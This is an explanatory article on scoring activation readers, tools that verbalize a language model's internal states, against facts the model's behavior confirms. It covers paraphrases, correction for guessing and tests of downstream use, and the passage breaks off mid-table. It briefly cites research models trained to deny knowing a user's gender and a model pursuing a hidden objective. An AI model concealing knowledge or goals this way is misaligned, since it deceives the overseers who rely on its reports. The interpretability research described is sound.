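# Scoring activation readers against knowledge that a language model's behavior confirms

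## What activation readers do and why behavior is used to grade them

An activation reader is a system, usually itself a language model, that turns the internal states of another language model into plain-language statements. Activation readers are tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers want them mainly for finding things that a model represents but does not state in its output, such as a secret word or an assumption about the user's gender. A reader nearly always produces fluent text, but it is hard to check whether that text describes the model's internal states correctly. One way to check is to first establish, from the model's own answers and actions, which facts it reliably has and which it lacks. Researchers then count how many of the known facts the reader misses and how many facts it makes up.

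### What a reader receives

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called an activation, and in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, it has 4,096 entries. Because the layers mix in information from earlier tokens, the activation at the last token of a name may contain information about who the person is and some of what the model associates with them.

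In *Activation Oracles*, for example, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) further trained the target model (the model whose internal states the reader will read) on 500 invented biographies and interviews for each of 100 fictional people. One of these people is Maria Silva, whose favorite food in the paper's illustration is pizza. The researchers then gave the target model only the words "My name is Maria Silva" and saved the activations from a layer halfway through the model. Because the prompt doesn't mention pizza, any trace of it in the activations must come from the target model's weights, the parameters in which training stores what a model has learned.

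Now the reader. Its prompt contains the number of the layer, a row of question marks (one per saved activation) and an ordinary question: "What is this person's favorite food?" The question marks are placeholders. After the reader's second layer, the researchers add each saved activation to whatever the reader has computed at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · (v / ‖v‖)

Here h is the reader's own activation at the placeholder, v is the saved one, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ rescales it to the size of the reader's own activation, so vectors from different sources have comparable lengths. The reader then generates an answer as any language model would. The correct answer is "pizza". If the reader writes "sushi", or that the model has no information about this person, the fault could lie with the reader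 or the choice of activations, or the target model may never have learned the fact.

### Four kinds of reader and what their training rewards

The simplest readers need no training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) take an activation from one prompt and write it over a placeholder in a second prompt that asks for the information, such as "Tell me facts about X", where X is the placeholder. The reader is often the target model itself. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) do much the same with a request to repeat or summarize a message, using the activation in place of the message. Both methods rely on a language model trained mainly to predict the next token, which rewards plausible continuations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the computation after the patch can add information that the activation never held. Chen and colleagues give the example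 of a reader that writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" when the activation may hold only "Mount Everest". To address this, they give each output word a relevancy score, which is its probability with the activation in place minus its probability without it. The score identifies words that depend on the activation, but those words can still be wrong about the target model.

Language models do not normally receive an activation in place of a word, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents training them to read activations as the solution. This training needs activations paired with right answers, which nobody has ready-made. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) create such pairs by putting an instruction before a user's message, such as one telling the target model to adopt a certain manner, and having a GPT model write questions and answers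 about that instruction. A copy of the target model then learns to give those answers from the activations. "What is the assistant's tone?" has a right answer here because the researchers wrote the tone into the prompt. The abstract of *LatentQA* calls such a dataset "pseudo-labeled", which is fair because the labels describe what the researchers put in the prompt and only assume that the activations carry it.

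Activation oracles are readers of this type with broader training, meant to answer any question. Karvonen and colleagues train theirs on about a million examples. Some 64,000 come from the data just described, and 336,000 are yes/no questions adapted from existing classification datasets. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle is given activations from a stretch of text and has to produce the tokens just before or just after it. The closest of these tasks to a test of knowledge is the yes/no question "Is this statement true?", asked about activations from sentences like "The city of Paris is in Italy." But the label comes from the dataset, so the oracle is rewarded for answering "No" whether or not the target model knows where Paris is.

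This training also doesn't teach an oracle when to hold back. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle, which wasn't trained to express uncertainty, often answers even when its confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) points out that the answers come with no measure of confidence. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the LatentQA questions are about details of a user's prompt rather than the target model's own reasoning, and they probably also encourage the opposite fault by rewarding vague answers, which can't be marked wrong.

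*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) puts a bottleneck between the activation and the answer. An encoder compares each activation with a dictionary of 32,768 directions, or concepts, and keeps the 16 strongest. A decoder, again a copy of the target model with a small trainable addition, receives only those concepts and the question. The encoder never receives the question, so it cannot tailor its selection. The two first train together on web text cut into stretches of 16 tokens. The decoder gets the concepts from the middle stretch and must predict the tokens that follow, which rewards whatever helps predict upcoming text. The decoder alone then trains on questions about what the target model has assumed about a user, such as marital status. These labels do come from behavior, since the dataset keeps a conversation only if the target model's answers to several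 questions all fit the attribute. Of the objectives described here, this one comes closest to rewarding a true account of the target model's own state. But that state is an assumption the model formed in one conversation, and the objective does not reward accurate answers about stored facts like Maria Silva's favorite food.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) dispenses with labeled answers in its main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z, and a reconstructor turns z back into a vector. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

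L = E ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Their NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. Before this stage, the verbalizer is trained to imitate summaries of the input text written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which is largely why its descriptions are readable English. The descriptions don't have to be true, because a detail affects the score only by making the reconstruction better or worse. NLAs do invent details, and a true detail, such as somebody's favorite food, may barely improve the reconstruction. An NLA also can't be asked questions unless it is fine-tuned to answer them, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried. Without that fine-tuning, a researcher can only check whether the descriptions happen to mention food.

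To directly reward a reader for reporting what the target model knows, training would need examples whose right answer depends on that knowledge. For instance, the right answer would be "pizza" if the target model has learned the biographies and "it does not know" if it has not. Building such examples requires determining what the target model knows without using the reader.

### Why behavior stands in for an answer key

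Nobody can look up what an activation encodes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the NLA work, explains that the developers can't check an explanation directly, so they score reconstruction, which means checking whether the explanation is good enough to rebuild the activation. Another indirect check is to test the reader on information that the prompt makes obvious, such as a user's occupation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use such tests to compare NLAs with one another, but they concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of them. A reader that recovered the prompt from the activations and answered from that, a shortcut known as text inversion, would probably do well too.

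A target model's behavior gives evidence of what it knows that doesn't depend on the activation reader. Suppose the model says "pizza" however the question is worded, and also picks pizza when asked to order Maria Silva's dinner. Then it has the fact in some usable form, whatever its activations look like. Huang and colleagues' whole approach likewise relies on being able to compare predictions about what a model will do with what it does.

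*Patchscopes* already uses a limited version of this idea. For its test of factual and commonsense knowledge, Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only the facts that the target model, GPT-J, produced within 20 tokens when continuing an ordinary prompt. This left 1,453 data points across 12 relations, such as the one between a company and its CEO. Without this filter, a reader might have failed to name a CEO only because GPT-J had not learned the name.

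But one correct completion is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained on fictional people answered over 80% of open questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions on the same facts, where guessing would get about 50%. Whether such a model knows what Maria Silva likes to eat therefore depends on the test, so the experimenter has to fix the test and the pass mark beforehand. An item is verified-known if the target model passes the test on it, and verified-absent if there is positive reason, beyond a single wrong answer, to think the model lacks the fact.

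This procedure grades readers on facts that a model would reveal if asked, although people want readers for what models conceal. Measuring an error rate requires cases with checkable answers, and a reader that fails on Maria Silva's pizza gives little reason to trust it about hidden goals. We still have to assume that a good score carries over to concealed matters. Checking a reader against a model's actions makes this assumption somewhat smaller, because actions can reveal knowledge that the model denies having. One set of models in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues had learned to fit their replies to a user of a particular gender and to deny, when asked, that they had this information. Their other replies still showed that they had it.

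### The two-by-two table

Once the items are sorted, each goes into a cell according to the reader's response. In the simplest case, the reader outputs either the fact or a denial, meaning a statement that the target model does not know or represent the fact.

| | Reader states a specific fact | Reader denies that the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| **Verified-known item** | Hit, if the fact is the right one | Miss |
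| **Verified-absent item** | Unsupported claim (false positive) | Correct denial |

Recall is the share of verified-known items that the reader reports correctly. Precision is the share of the reader's specific claims that the target model's behavior supports. In the simple case:

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

precision = hits / (hits + unsupported claims)

A wrong answer on a known item ("sushi" for Maria Silva) counts against both figures, because the reader did not report the fact and also gave an answer that the model's behavior does not confirm.

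Suppose a set has 100 known and 100 absent items. The reader gets 60 of the known facts right and denies the other 40. On the absent items, it makes 30 claims and 70 denials. Recall is 60/100, or 60%, and precision is 60/90, about 67%. If the set had 300 absent items and the reader made unsupported claims at the same rate, it would make 90 of them. Recall would stay at 60%, but precision would drop to 60/150, or 40%, even though the reader had not changed. A precision figure therefore means little without the mix of items. Recall alone is worse, because a reader that names a food for everybody is not penalized for answering about people the target model knows nothing about.

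### What the reader can see

The method's main limit is that the two sides of the table rest on different evidence. Behavior over many prompts shows that the target model can use a fact, but the reader receives only one set of activations from one prompt. A model may easily complete "Maria Silva's favorite food is" and still compute nothing about food while it processes "My name is Maria Silva". The table then records the reader's denial as a miss because the model can use the fact, even though the denial is correct about those activations.

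The choice of layer matters in the same way. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fed the words "Diana, Princess of Wales" to Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, and read the last token's activation layer by layer. In the first two layers, the resulting description was of a country in the United Kingdom, evidently Wales. By the fourth, it was of a title held by royal women, and it was not of Diana herself until the sixth. It would therefore be unfair to penalize a reader working on the second layer for failing to identify her. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar in a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. An NLA reading a layer just below the middle of the model produced terms connected with that objective, but NLAs reading two-thirds of the way up did not.

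A miss in the table may be a failure of the reader. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between the presence of a concept in an activation and an oracle's ability to put it into words, and a miss does not show which of the two was lacking.

Behavior can also understate what a model knows. On yes/no questions about fictional people, the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues outscored some of the Llama and Qwen models they were reading. The researchers suggest that the oracles may access information that those models struggle to use in that format. An experimenter who took the models' wrong yes/no answers as proof that they lacked the facts would have marked correct readings as unsupported.

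## Selecting facts the model answers reliably: paraphrases and correction for guessing

A model can pass one test on Maria Silva's favorite food and fail another, so the experimenter has to decide on the questions, how to sample answers and the pass mark before running any reader. The steps described here come from several studies of factual question answering. None of those studies graded an activation reader, so applying their settings to one takes some judgment.

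### Writing the item and its variants

Each item starts as one fact with one short answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took questions from two public sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and excluded any whose answer was a date range or had the form "either X or Y". Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built their items from Wikipedia and also required answers that don't change over time and aren't easy to guess from the surrounding text. They put every question to a language model with web search and discarded a fact if any of its questions had several answers or needed clarification. About 2,200 of the 5,000 candidate facts remained.

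The items also have to suit the target model. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a common target for activation readers, on about 1,100 SimpleQA questions. It answered only 0.9% correctly, or about ten questions, which is far too few for a set of known facts.

A paraphrase should ask the same question without giving away any of the answer. "Which food does Maria Silva like best?" is a fair rewording of the original question. "Which Italian dish does Maria Silva like best?" gives away part of the answer, and "What does Maria Silva usually have for dinner?" asks about something else. The checklist in *Hallucination-R1* (2026) covers both faults. A judge model uses it to reject any paraphrase that adds a question, condition or piece of information, or that changes an entity, time, place, number or relationship. The paraphrase must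 also keep the main entity and the point of the question explicit.

Faghih and colleagues automate this step. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each question according to a hint, such as reordering the clauses, using safe synonyms or adopting a formal tone. The researchers drop rewrites that share at least 80% of their words with the original. A judge model then decides whether the two questions ask the same thing, and a smaller model checks that each implies the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the pipeline on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the question set. On one set of math problems, requiring a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, to agree as well reduced the average number of accepted paraphrases per question from 8.4 to 4.4.

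Some bad paraphrases get through even a good pipeline, and this affects the choice of pass mark. Human agreement on SimpleQA was 96.9%. If the other 3.1% are bad paraphrases scattered at random, a set of ten contains at least one about 27% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁰) and two or more about 4% of the time. An experimenter who requires ten correct answers out of ten will then reject many facts because of a faulty question. Requiring nine out of ten avoids most of these rejections.

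The instructions around the question should vary too. Kim and colleagues use three that request a bare answer in different words, such as "Return a concise answer only." A fourth allows the model to answer "I don't know" if it is uncertain, which is worth including because a model that has to answer will often guess.

### Sampling and matching answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the experimenter has to choose how to pick one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. Faghih and colleagues use deterministic decoding, so that any change in the answer comes from the wording. Calderon and colleagues sample eight answers per question at a temperature of 1. Either method is defensible, but the experimenter has to use the same one for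 all items, since some facts appear only in sampled answers.

When grading a reader, it also makes sense to turn off the model's reasoning before it answers. Calderon and colleagues do this in part of their tests because a reasoning model can work out or guess a fact from other facts it has. A reader given activations from "My name is Maria Silva" has no access to conclusions the model would reach several hundred tokens later.

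A person or a program must then decide which answers are right. Exact matching takes little compute and works for single words and names, but it marks "pizza margherita" wrong if the answer key says "pizza". A language model can judge such cases, though it also makes mistakes. Faghih and colleagues use four judge models to label answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and accept a label only if at least three judges agree, including both from OpenAI.

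Calderon and colleagues have a fourth label for answers that are right at the wrong level of detail, such as "Italian food". They compute a grade for each question from the clear cases only:

grade = correct / (correct + incorrect)

This works well in their data, where fewer than 5% of answers are refusals or partial matches, but it would be a poor choice for a model that often declines to answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, did not attempt 96% of the SimpleQA questions in tests by Faghih and colleagues. With seven refusals and one right answer, the grade is 1/(1 + 0), a perfect score. An experimenter who wants reliably known facts should divide the number of right answers by the total, including refusals, which gives 1/8 here.

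### Lenient and strict rules

With answers marked, the experimenter can compute an item's paraphrase consistency:

paraphrase consistency = versions answered correctly / versions asked

A threshold on this number determines whether a fact is selected. The most lenient threshold requires the model to answer only one version correctly, and the strictest requires it to answer all of them correctly. The choice matters because models don't always answer every version the same way. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, on average, 15% to 30% of benchmark questions get at least two different answers from the same model across paraphrases.

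Faghih and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls under the strictest rule. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. The table gives some of their results on the factual questions.

| Model | SimpleQA, original wording | SimpleQA, every wording | TruthfulQA, original wording | TruthfulQA, every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 25.0% | 76.3% | 58.5% |
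| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 7.6% | 56.6% | 40.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 2.1% | 52.3% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.5% | 1.0% | 28.8% | 13.1% |

Average accuracy hides most of this instability because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both in the original wording and by majority vote over the versions, yet its result changed on 23% of the questions, for instance from correct to incorrect or from a refusal to an answer. By contrast, the lenient rule raises the count, in some cases adding about 30% of all questions to those the model answered correctly in the original wording.

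Each rule introduces a different error into a reader's score. Suppose a set has 60 facts that the target model gets right in nearly every wording, 40 that it gets right in only a few, and 100 that it never gets right. The reader correctly names 48 of the 60 and 8 of the 40, makes 10 unsupported claims about the last 100, and denies the rest.

| Treatment of the 40 fragile facts | Recall | Precision |
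|---|---|---|
| Count them as known | 56/100 = 56% | 56/66 = 85% |
| Leave them out | 48/60 = 80% | 48/58 = 83% |
| Count them as absent | 48/60 = 80% | 48/66 = 73% |

Counting the 40 fragile facts as known lowers recall, and many of the added misses may be unfair. If the model produces a fact in only 2 of 10 wordings, there is little reason to expect that fact in the activations from one particular prompt. Some of the 40 may also be lucky guesses. Counting all 40 as absent is worse, because the reader's 8 correct readings become false positives. Leaving them out is best for a headline figure, although recall then covers only facts that the model has firmly learned. The experimenter can still report results on the fragile facts separately, because they are informative.

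The example also shows why the threshold has to be set before the reader is scored. The same reader has a recall of 56% or 80% depending on the rule, so someone who chose the rule after seeing the scores could choose whichever gave the result they wanted.

The threshold "every version correct" also gets harder to meet as the number of versions grows. A model that answers each version correctly with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, gets all 10 right about 60% of the time, but all 30 right only 21% of the time. Two experimenters with the same model and the same rule would select different facts because one of them wrote more paraphrases. The pass rate changes less with the number of versions if the threshold is a share, such as nine out of ten. The same model passes that test 91% of the time with 10 versions and 94% of the time with 30 (27 or more correct).

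### How many variants are enough

Kim and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on the number of variants. They study hallucination, which they define as a confidently wrong answer, and want to separate errors that come from missing knowledge from errors that rewording can fix. They use the lenient rule, which counts knowledge as accessible if the model answers correctly under any tested condition without hints or changes to its weights.

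They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 30 paraphrases of each question, using the three answer-only instructions and five decoding settings. One setting was greedy. The other four combined temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7 with two limits on how far down the list of probable tokens sampling could go. This gave 450 answers per question (30 × 3 × 5). A second scheme added the instruction that invites "I don't know", bringing the total to 600 answers per question.

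A question that the model gets wrong in its original form then receives one of three labels. It is a semantic illusion if the model answers any variant correctly. If the model answers no variant correctly, the question is labeled confabulation when the model never expresses uncertainty and expressed uncertainty when it does so at least once.

To find out how many paraphrases this takes, Kim and colleagues drew smaller subsets from the 30 and compared the resulting labels with those from the full pool. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two sets of labels would reach by chance:

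κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With about ten variants, kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, reached roughly 0.8. An observed agreement of 90% would give that value if chance alone produced 50%. The labels were fairly stable across decoding settings. Llama gave word-for-word identical answers in only 34% of comparisons, but the labels agreed in 85%. The researchers therefore recommend using about ten variants with greedy or low-temperature decoding, and plotting how the labels stabilize on one's own data.

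They also checked whether the paraphrases had introduced hints. For each one, they compared the log-probability of the right answer given the paraphrase with that given the original question. The differences centered near zero, both for questions that rewording could fix and for those it could not. So the right answers do not generally seem to come from helpful wording, although individual paraphrases could still contain hints.

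Some evidence suggests that the labels capture a real difference. Kim and colleagues ran existing methods for detecting and correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original question. Methods based on uncertainty estimates corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations.

This is weaker support for using ten variants to select known facts than the kappa suggests. The comparison is with labels from the study's own 30 paraphrases, because nobody has an independent record of what the models know. The smaller subsets also come from that same pool, so a fact answered correctly with ten paraphrases also counts as correct with 30. The labels can disagree about whether a fact is ever answered correctly only when one of the other 20 paraphrases elicits a right answer that the ten did not. Kim and colleagues accordingly treat their confabulation rate as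 an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge.

More importantly, their labels classify errors, so a question that the model answers correctly in its original wording counts as no hallucination, whatever happens in the other 30 wordings. The labels don't measure whether a model gets *nearly all* versions right, and ten versions give only a rough estimate of that. Suppose the model would answer 80% of all possible rewordings of a fact correctly. If the versions are independent, the fact passes a test requiring at least nine correct answers out of ten 38% of the time, but one requiring at least 27 out of 30 only 12% of the time. Ten variants are enough for a first sort, but borderline items should get more.

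In the study, semantic illusions were rarely close to being reliable knowledge. The median question of this kind was answered correctly on 17% of variants by Gemma and 13% by Llama, yet a lenient rule would count all such questions as known. When the prompt invited the models to say "I don't know", confabulations with ten variants fell from 36% of errors to 4%, while expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. This suggests that many confident wrong answers were guesses that the models would sometimes withhold if the prompt allowed it. It doesn't show that the models usually declined, because one uncertain reply was enough to change the label.

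Testing paraphrases is more work than asking the model how sure it is, but a model's stated confidence does not reliably flag wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues requested a confidence score with each answer, models from several families gave high scores to wrong answers. Only outright refusals came with scores near zero, and those can be identified without a score.

### Grading facts by degree

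Earlier work had already sorted facts into more categories than known and unknown. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used four categories to identify which facts were new to a model before training it on them. The model, Google's PaLM 2-S, was a base model not trained to follow instructions, so they showed it four solved examples before each question. They repeated this with ten different sets of examples, taking one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers each time. They counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the key, and used the results to assign each fact to a category.

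| Category | Rule | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All greedy answers are right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Only sampled answers are ever right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

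The wording of the question stayed the same throughout, so this scheme tests sensitivity to the surrounding prompt rather than to paraphrase. The categories predicted later behavior. In versions of the model that the researchers fine-tuned on other facts and stopped training early, accuracy was at least 95% on HighlyKnown questions, 53% to 70% on MaybeKnown, 6% to 14% on WeaklyKnown and below 2% on Unknown. With fewer than ten sets of examples, more of the questions classed as Unknown turned out to be answerable after fine-tuning. The scheme required 170 answers per fact and over 15 million in total.

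HighlyKnown is the obvious category to borrow for a reader's known set. A more lenient rule would also admit WeaklyKnown facts, some of which the model may only be guessing. When asked what Scott McGrew does for a living, the model gave answers including film director, actor, musician and, in one sample, the correct answer, journalist. It may faintly remember the fact, or it may be guessing common occupations. With 160 sampled answers, even a 1% chance of guessing right on each gives an 80% chance of at least one correct answer, if the guesses are independent. Taking more samples raises that chance, which makes a lenient rule more lenient.

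Calderon and colleagues later combined both kinds of rule. They count a fact as known only if the model passes four questions about it, and the model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. They use a lenient rule for a separate notion, encoding, to identify facts that a model has stored but can't recall. The rule for knowing is strict across questions but fairly relaxed within each one. A model with 5 right answers out of 8 on all four questions passes with 20 out of 32, while a model with 8 out of 8 on three questions and 4 out of 8 on the last one fails with 28 out of 32. This is reasonable if the aim is to find facts the model can recall however the question is worded, but a reader's known set should probably also require a higher share of right answers within each question.

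### Correcting for guessing

Faghih and colleagues defend the lenient count on the grounds that a correct free-form answer is very unlikely to be a guess. A model guessing the capital of France, for example, would have thousands of cities to choose from. The argument is good for cities but weaker for occupations, and it fails for yes/no or multiple-choice questions, because a model that knows nothing will get many of them right by guessing.

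Chance-corrected accuracy adjusts for this. Suppose the model knows a share *k* of the items and always gets those right. On the rest it guesses, and each guess is right with probability *c*. Its accuracy *a* is then:

a = k + (1 − k)c

Solving for *k* gives the correction:

k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Corrected accuracy is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. A model that answers 70% of four-option questions correctly has a corrected accuracy of (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.60. With two options, the same 70% gives (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.40. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with accuracy in place of agreement. For the models that Karvonen and colleagues trained on fictional people, 55% on yes/no questions becomes 0.10, so the gap between their yes/no and open-question scores looks even larger than in the raw figures.

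The derivation assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, but models often have partial knowledge. If a model can rule out two of four options, its chance of guessing right is 50%, and the corrected score for an accuracy of 70% should be 0.40 instead of 0.60. Correcting for all four options therefore overstates what the model knows. Using wrong options that are about as plausible as the right one reduces this error.

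Corrected accuracy describes a whole set of items. The experimenter also has to decide about each individual item, and the risk there is that a fact the model lacks will pass the threshold by luck. With ten versions of a question and a pass mark of nine, the probability of this is:

P(9 or 10 correct) = 10c⁹(1 − c) + c¹⁰

For yes/no questions, *c* is 0.5 and the result is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%, so about 107 of every 10,000 facts that the model lacks would get into the known set. With four options, the probability is about 0.003%, or less than one fact in 10,000.

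Even a 1.1% rate can matter if many unknown facts go into the test. Suppose the pool has 10,000 facts that the model lacks and 1,000 that it knows, and all of the latter pass. The known set then has 1,107 items, nearly 10% of which the model doesn't know. A perfect reader would correctly mark those 107 as unknown, but they would count as misses and lower its recall by almost ten points. Testing more versions of each item reduces this error. If the model must get 18 out of 20 correct, the same share as before, only about 2 in 10,000 unknown yes/no items would pass.

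### When the same guess repeats

All of these figures treat the ten answers as independent guesses. That assumption is unjustified for a language model that lacks a fact, because the model may have an answering habit that will affect every version of the question.

Suppose a model knows none of the 10,000 facts and answers "yes" to everything. If "yes" is the right answer for half of the items, the model gets ten out of ten on 5,000 of them, whereas the calculation above predicted that 107 would pass. Similarly, if the right answers to multiple-choice questions are spread evenly over four positions, a model that always picks option C passes 2,500 items, whereas the calculation predicted less than one. Corrected accuracy is correctly 0 for both models, but it is computed over the whole set. A threshold applied to each item still counts thousands of unknown facts as known.

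Even a much weaker tendency to repeat guesses makes the original estimate far too low. Suppose the model gives the same arbitrary answer to all ten versions of 20% of the unknown yes/no items, and guesses independently on each version of the other 80%. The share that passes is 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.011, or about 11%. That is ten times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the repeated guesses. Writing more paraphrases won't help, because the model gives the same guess to those too.

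Some repetition of this kind is likely. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, 70% to 85% of questions got a single answer across all paraphrases, counting both right and wrong answers. Consistency shows that a model has a settled answer, but showing that the answer depends on the fact requires questions on which a habit and real knowledge would lead to different answers.

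**Reversed questions.** For a yes/no item, half of the versions should have "no" as the right answer. If Maria Silva's favorite food is pizza, five versions might ask whether it is pizza and five whether it is sushi. A model that always says "yes" then gets five out of ten and fails. The false alternative has to be plausible, since a model could reject "gravel" without knowing anything about her. Calderon and colleagues reverse questions differently, by swapping the two halves of the fact and asking for the person instead of the attribute. This test is demanding because models do worse on such questions even when they can recognize the right answer among several options. It also requires facts that identify one person, which a common favorite food does not. If the reader's task is to go from a name to a food, the model's failure in the opposite direction is not a good reason to exclude the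 item.

**Shuffled options.** Calderon and colleagues ask each multiple-choice question eight times, shuffling the options so that the right answer appears in each of the four positions twice. A model that always picks C therefore gets only two of the eight right. Shuffling doesn't correct for a preference for certain content, so a model that picks "pizza" wherever it appears will still pass when that is the right answer.

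**A baseline from the most common answer.** To correct for a model's habits about content, the experimenter can replace the nominal chance level with the accuracy the model would get by always giving the most common correct answer. If 30 of 100 people in the set like pizza best, a model that always answers "pizza" is right 30% of the time, even on open questions with no options. With *c* at 0.30, an accuracy of 70% is corrected to 0.57. For yes/no questions where 70% of the correct answers are "yes", the same accuracy is corrected to 0.

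This baseline depends on the answer key, which may not reflect how the target model guesses. The experimenter can check this more directly by asking the same questions about invented people who appear in no training data. If the model answers "pizza" for 40 out of 100 invented names, then "pizza" is its default, and the same answer for Maria Silva is weak evidence that it has learned anything about her. Items whose answer matches the default need stronger evidence, or the experimenter can leave them out.

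**Matched items with a different answer.** Besides giving a constant answer, a model might guess from a cue in the question, such as a surname that suggests a nationality. "Maria Silva" suggests Portugal or Brazil, and paraphrasing doesn't remove the cue because every paraphrase has to include the name. The experimenter can pair her with someone whose name gives the same cue but whose nationality is different, such as a Canadian named Ana Costa. A model that goes by the surname will give both women the same nationality and get at least one wrong. If the model instead makes an arbitrary fixed guess for each person from four options, it would get both right in one of 16 pairs on average, compared with one in four for single items.

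Requiring the model to pass on both people discards the item on Maria Silva whenever the model can't answer for Ana Costa, even if it reliably answers for Maria Silva. A milder rule loses fewer items by removing the item on Maria Silva from the known set only if the model answers "Brazilian" for both people, since the surname is then enough to explain the first answer. If the model answers "Brazilian" for Maria Silva but "I don't know" for Ana Costa, the surname alone can't explain the difference, and the item can stay.

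## Testing whether the model uses a fact it is not asked to state

A model that has only learned to produce a phrase can answer every wording of a question correctly and still fail at a task that requires the fact. A model can also apply a fact in its replies but refuse or be unable to state it. To catch both cases, the experimenter has to test downstream use by setting tasks that require the fact but don't ask for it.

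In one example from *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents from an imaginary world in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model then used this false law to solve physics problems. But when they gave it a text that stated the law and told it to look for errors, it correctly identified the law as false.

### Two-step questions, reversed questions and choices

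Two-step questions come from research on knowledge editing, which tries to change single facts in a trained model. Researchers used to check an edit mainly by asking for the new fact in several wordings. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked about the new fact's consequences instead. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. They edited GPT-J with ROME, a method that rewrites weights in one layer. The edited model recalled 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the multi-step questions, even though a question counted as answered if the model got any of three wordings right. Letting the model write out its steps raised the multi-step score to 19.9%.

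Before editing, GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the multi-step questions, even though Zhong and colleagues had removed every question that relied on a fact it couldn't recall. A wrong answer to a two-step question therefore does not show that the model lacks the fact.

Later studies therefore check the steps as well as the final answer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports accuracy separately for the edited fact, the unedited fact and the question that combines them. *PokeMQA* (2023) accepts an answer only if the intermediate answers that the model writes down are also exactly right. This excludes correct answers reached through a false step, but it requires the model to write its steps down.

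A correct answer to a reversed question, such as which person comes from Japan, is good evidence that the model has learned more than a phrase. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because models often fail on reversed questions, a weakness called the reversal curse. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) had to put the facts in some of their training documents in a fixed order to avoid this problem.

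The third kind of test is a choice or task whose outcome depends on the fact. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test that one, they had the model write code for a smart oven, describe temperature safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. A judge model decided whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers skipped ambiguous responses. Direct edits to the weights mostly failed these tests. Training on 40,000 synthetic documents about the false fact often succeeded, except with the most absurd facts.

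Such tasks resemble real use, but they are hard to score because a maintenance budget, for example, depends on many things besides oven temperature. A choice between two options is more practical for a reader's known set, as long as only one option fits the fact.

### A worked example

Suppose a model was trained on biographies in which Maria Silva comes from Japan. To test whether the model can use this fact, the experimenter asks four questions.

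| Question | Model | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Which country does Maria Silva come from? | Trained on the biographies | Direct recall |
| Which currency do people use in Japan? | Trained on the biographies | The second step alone |
| Maria Silva has just flown home and wants to pay for a taxi in cash. Which currency does she need? | Trained on the biographies | Use |
| The same taxi question | The same model without that training | Success without the fact |

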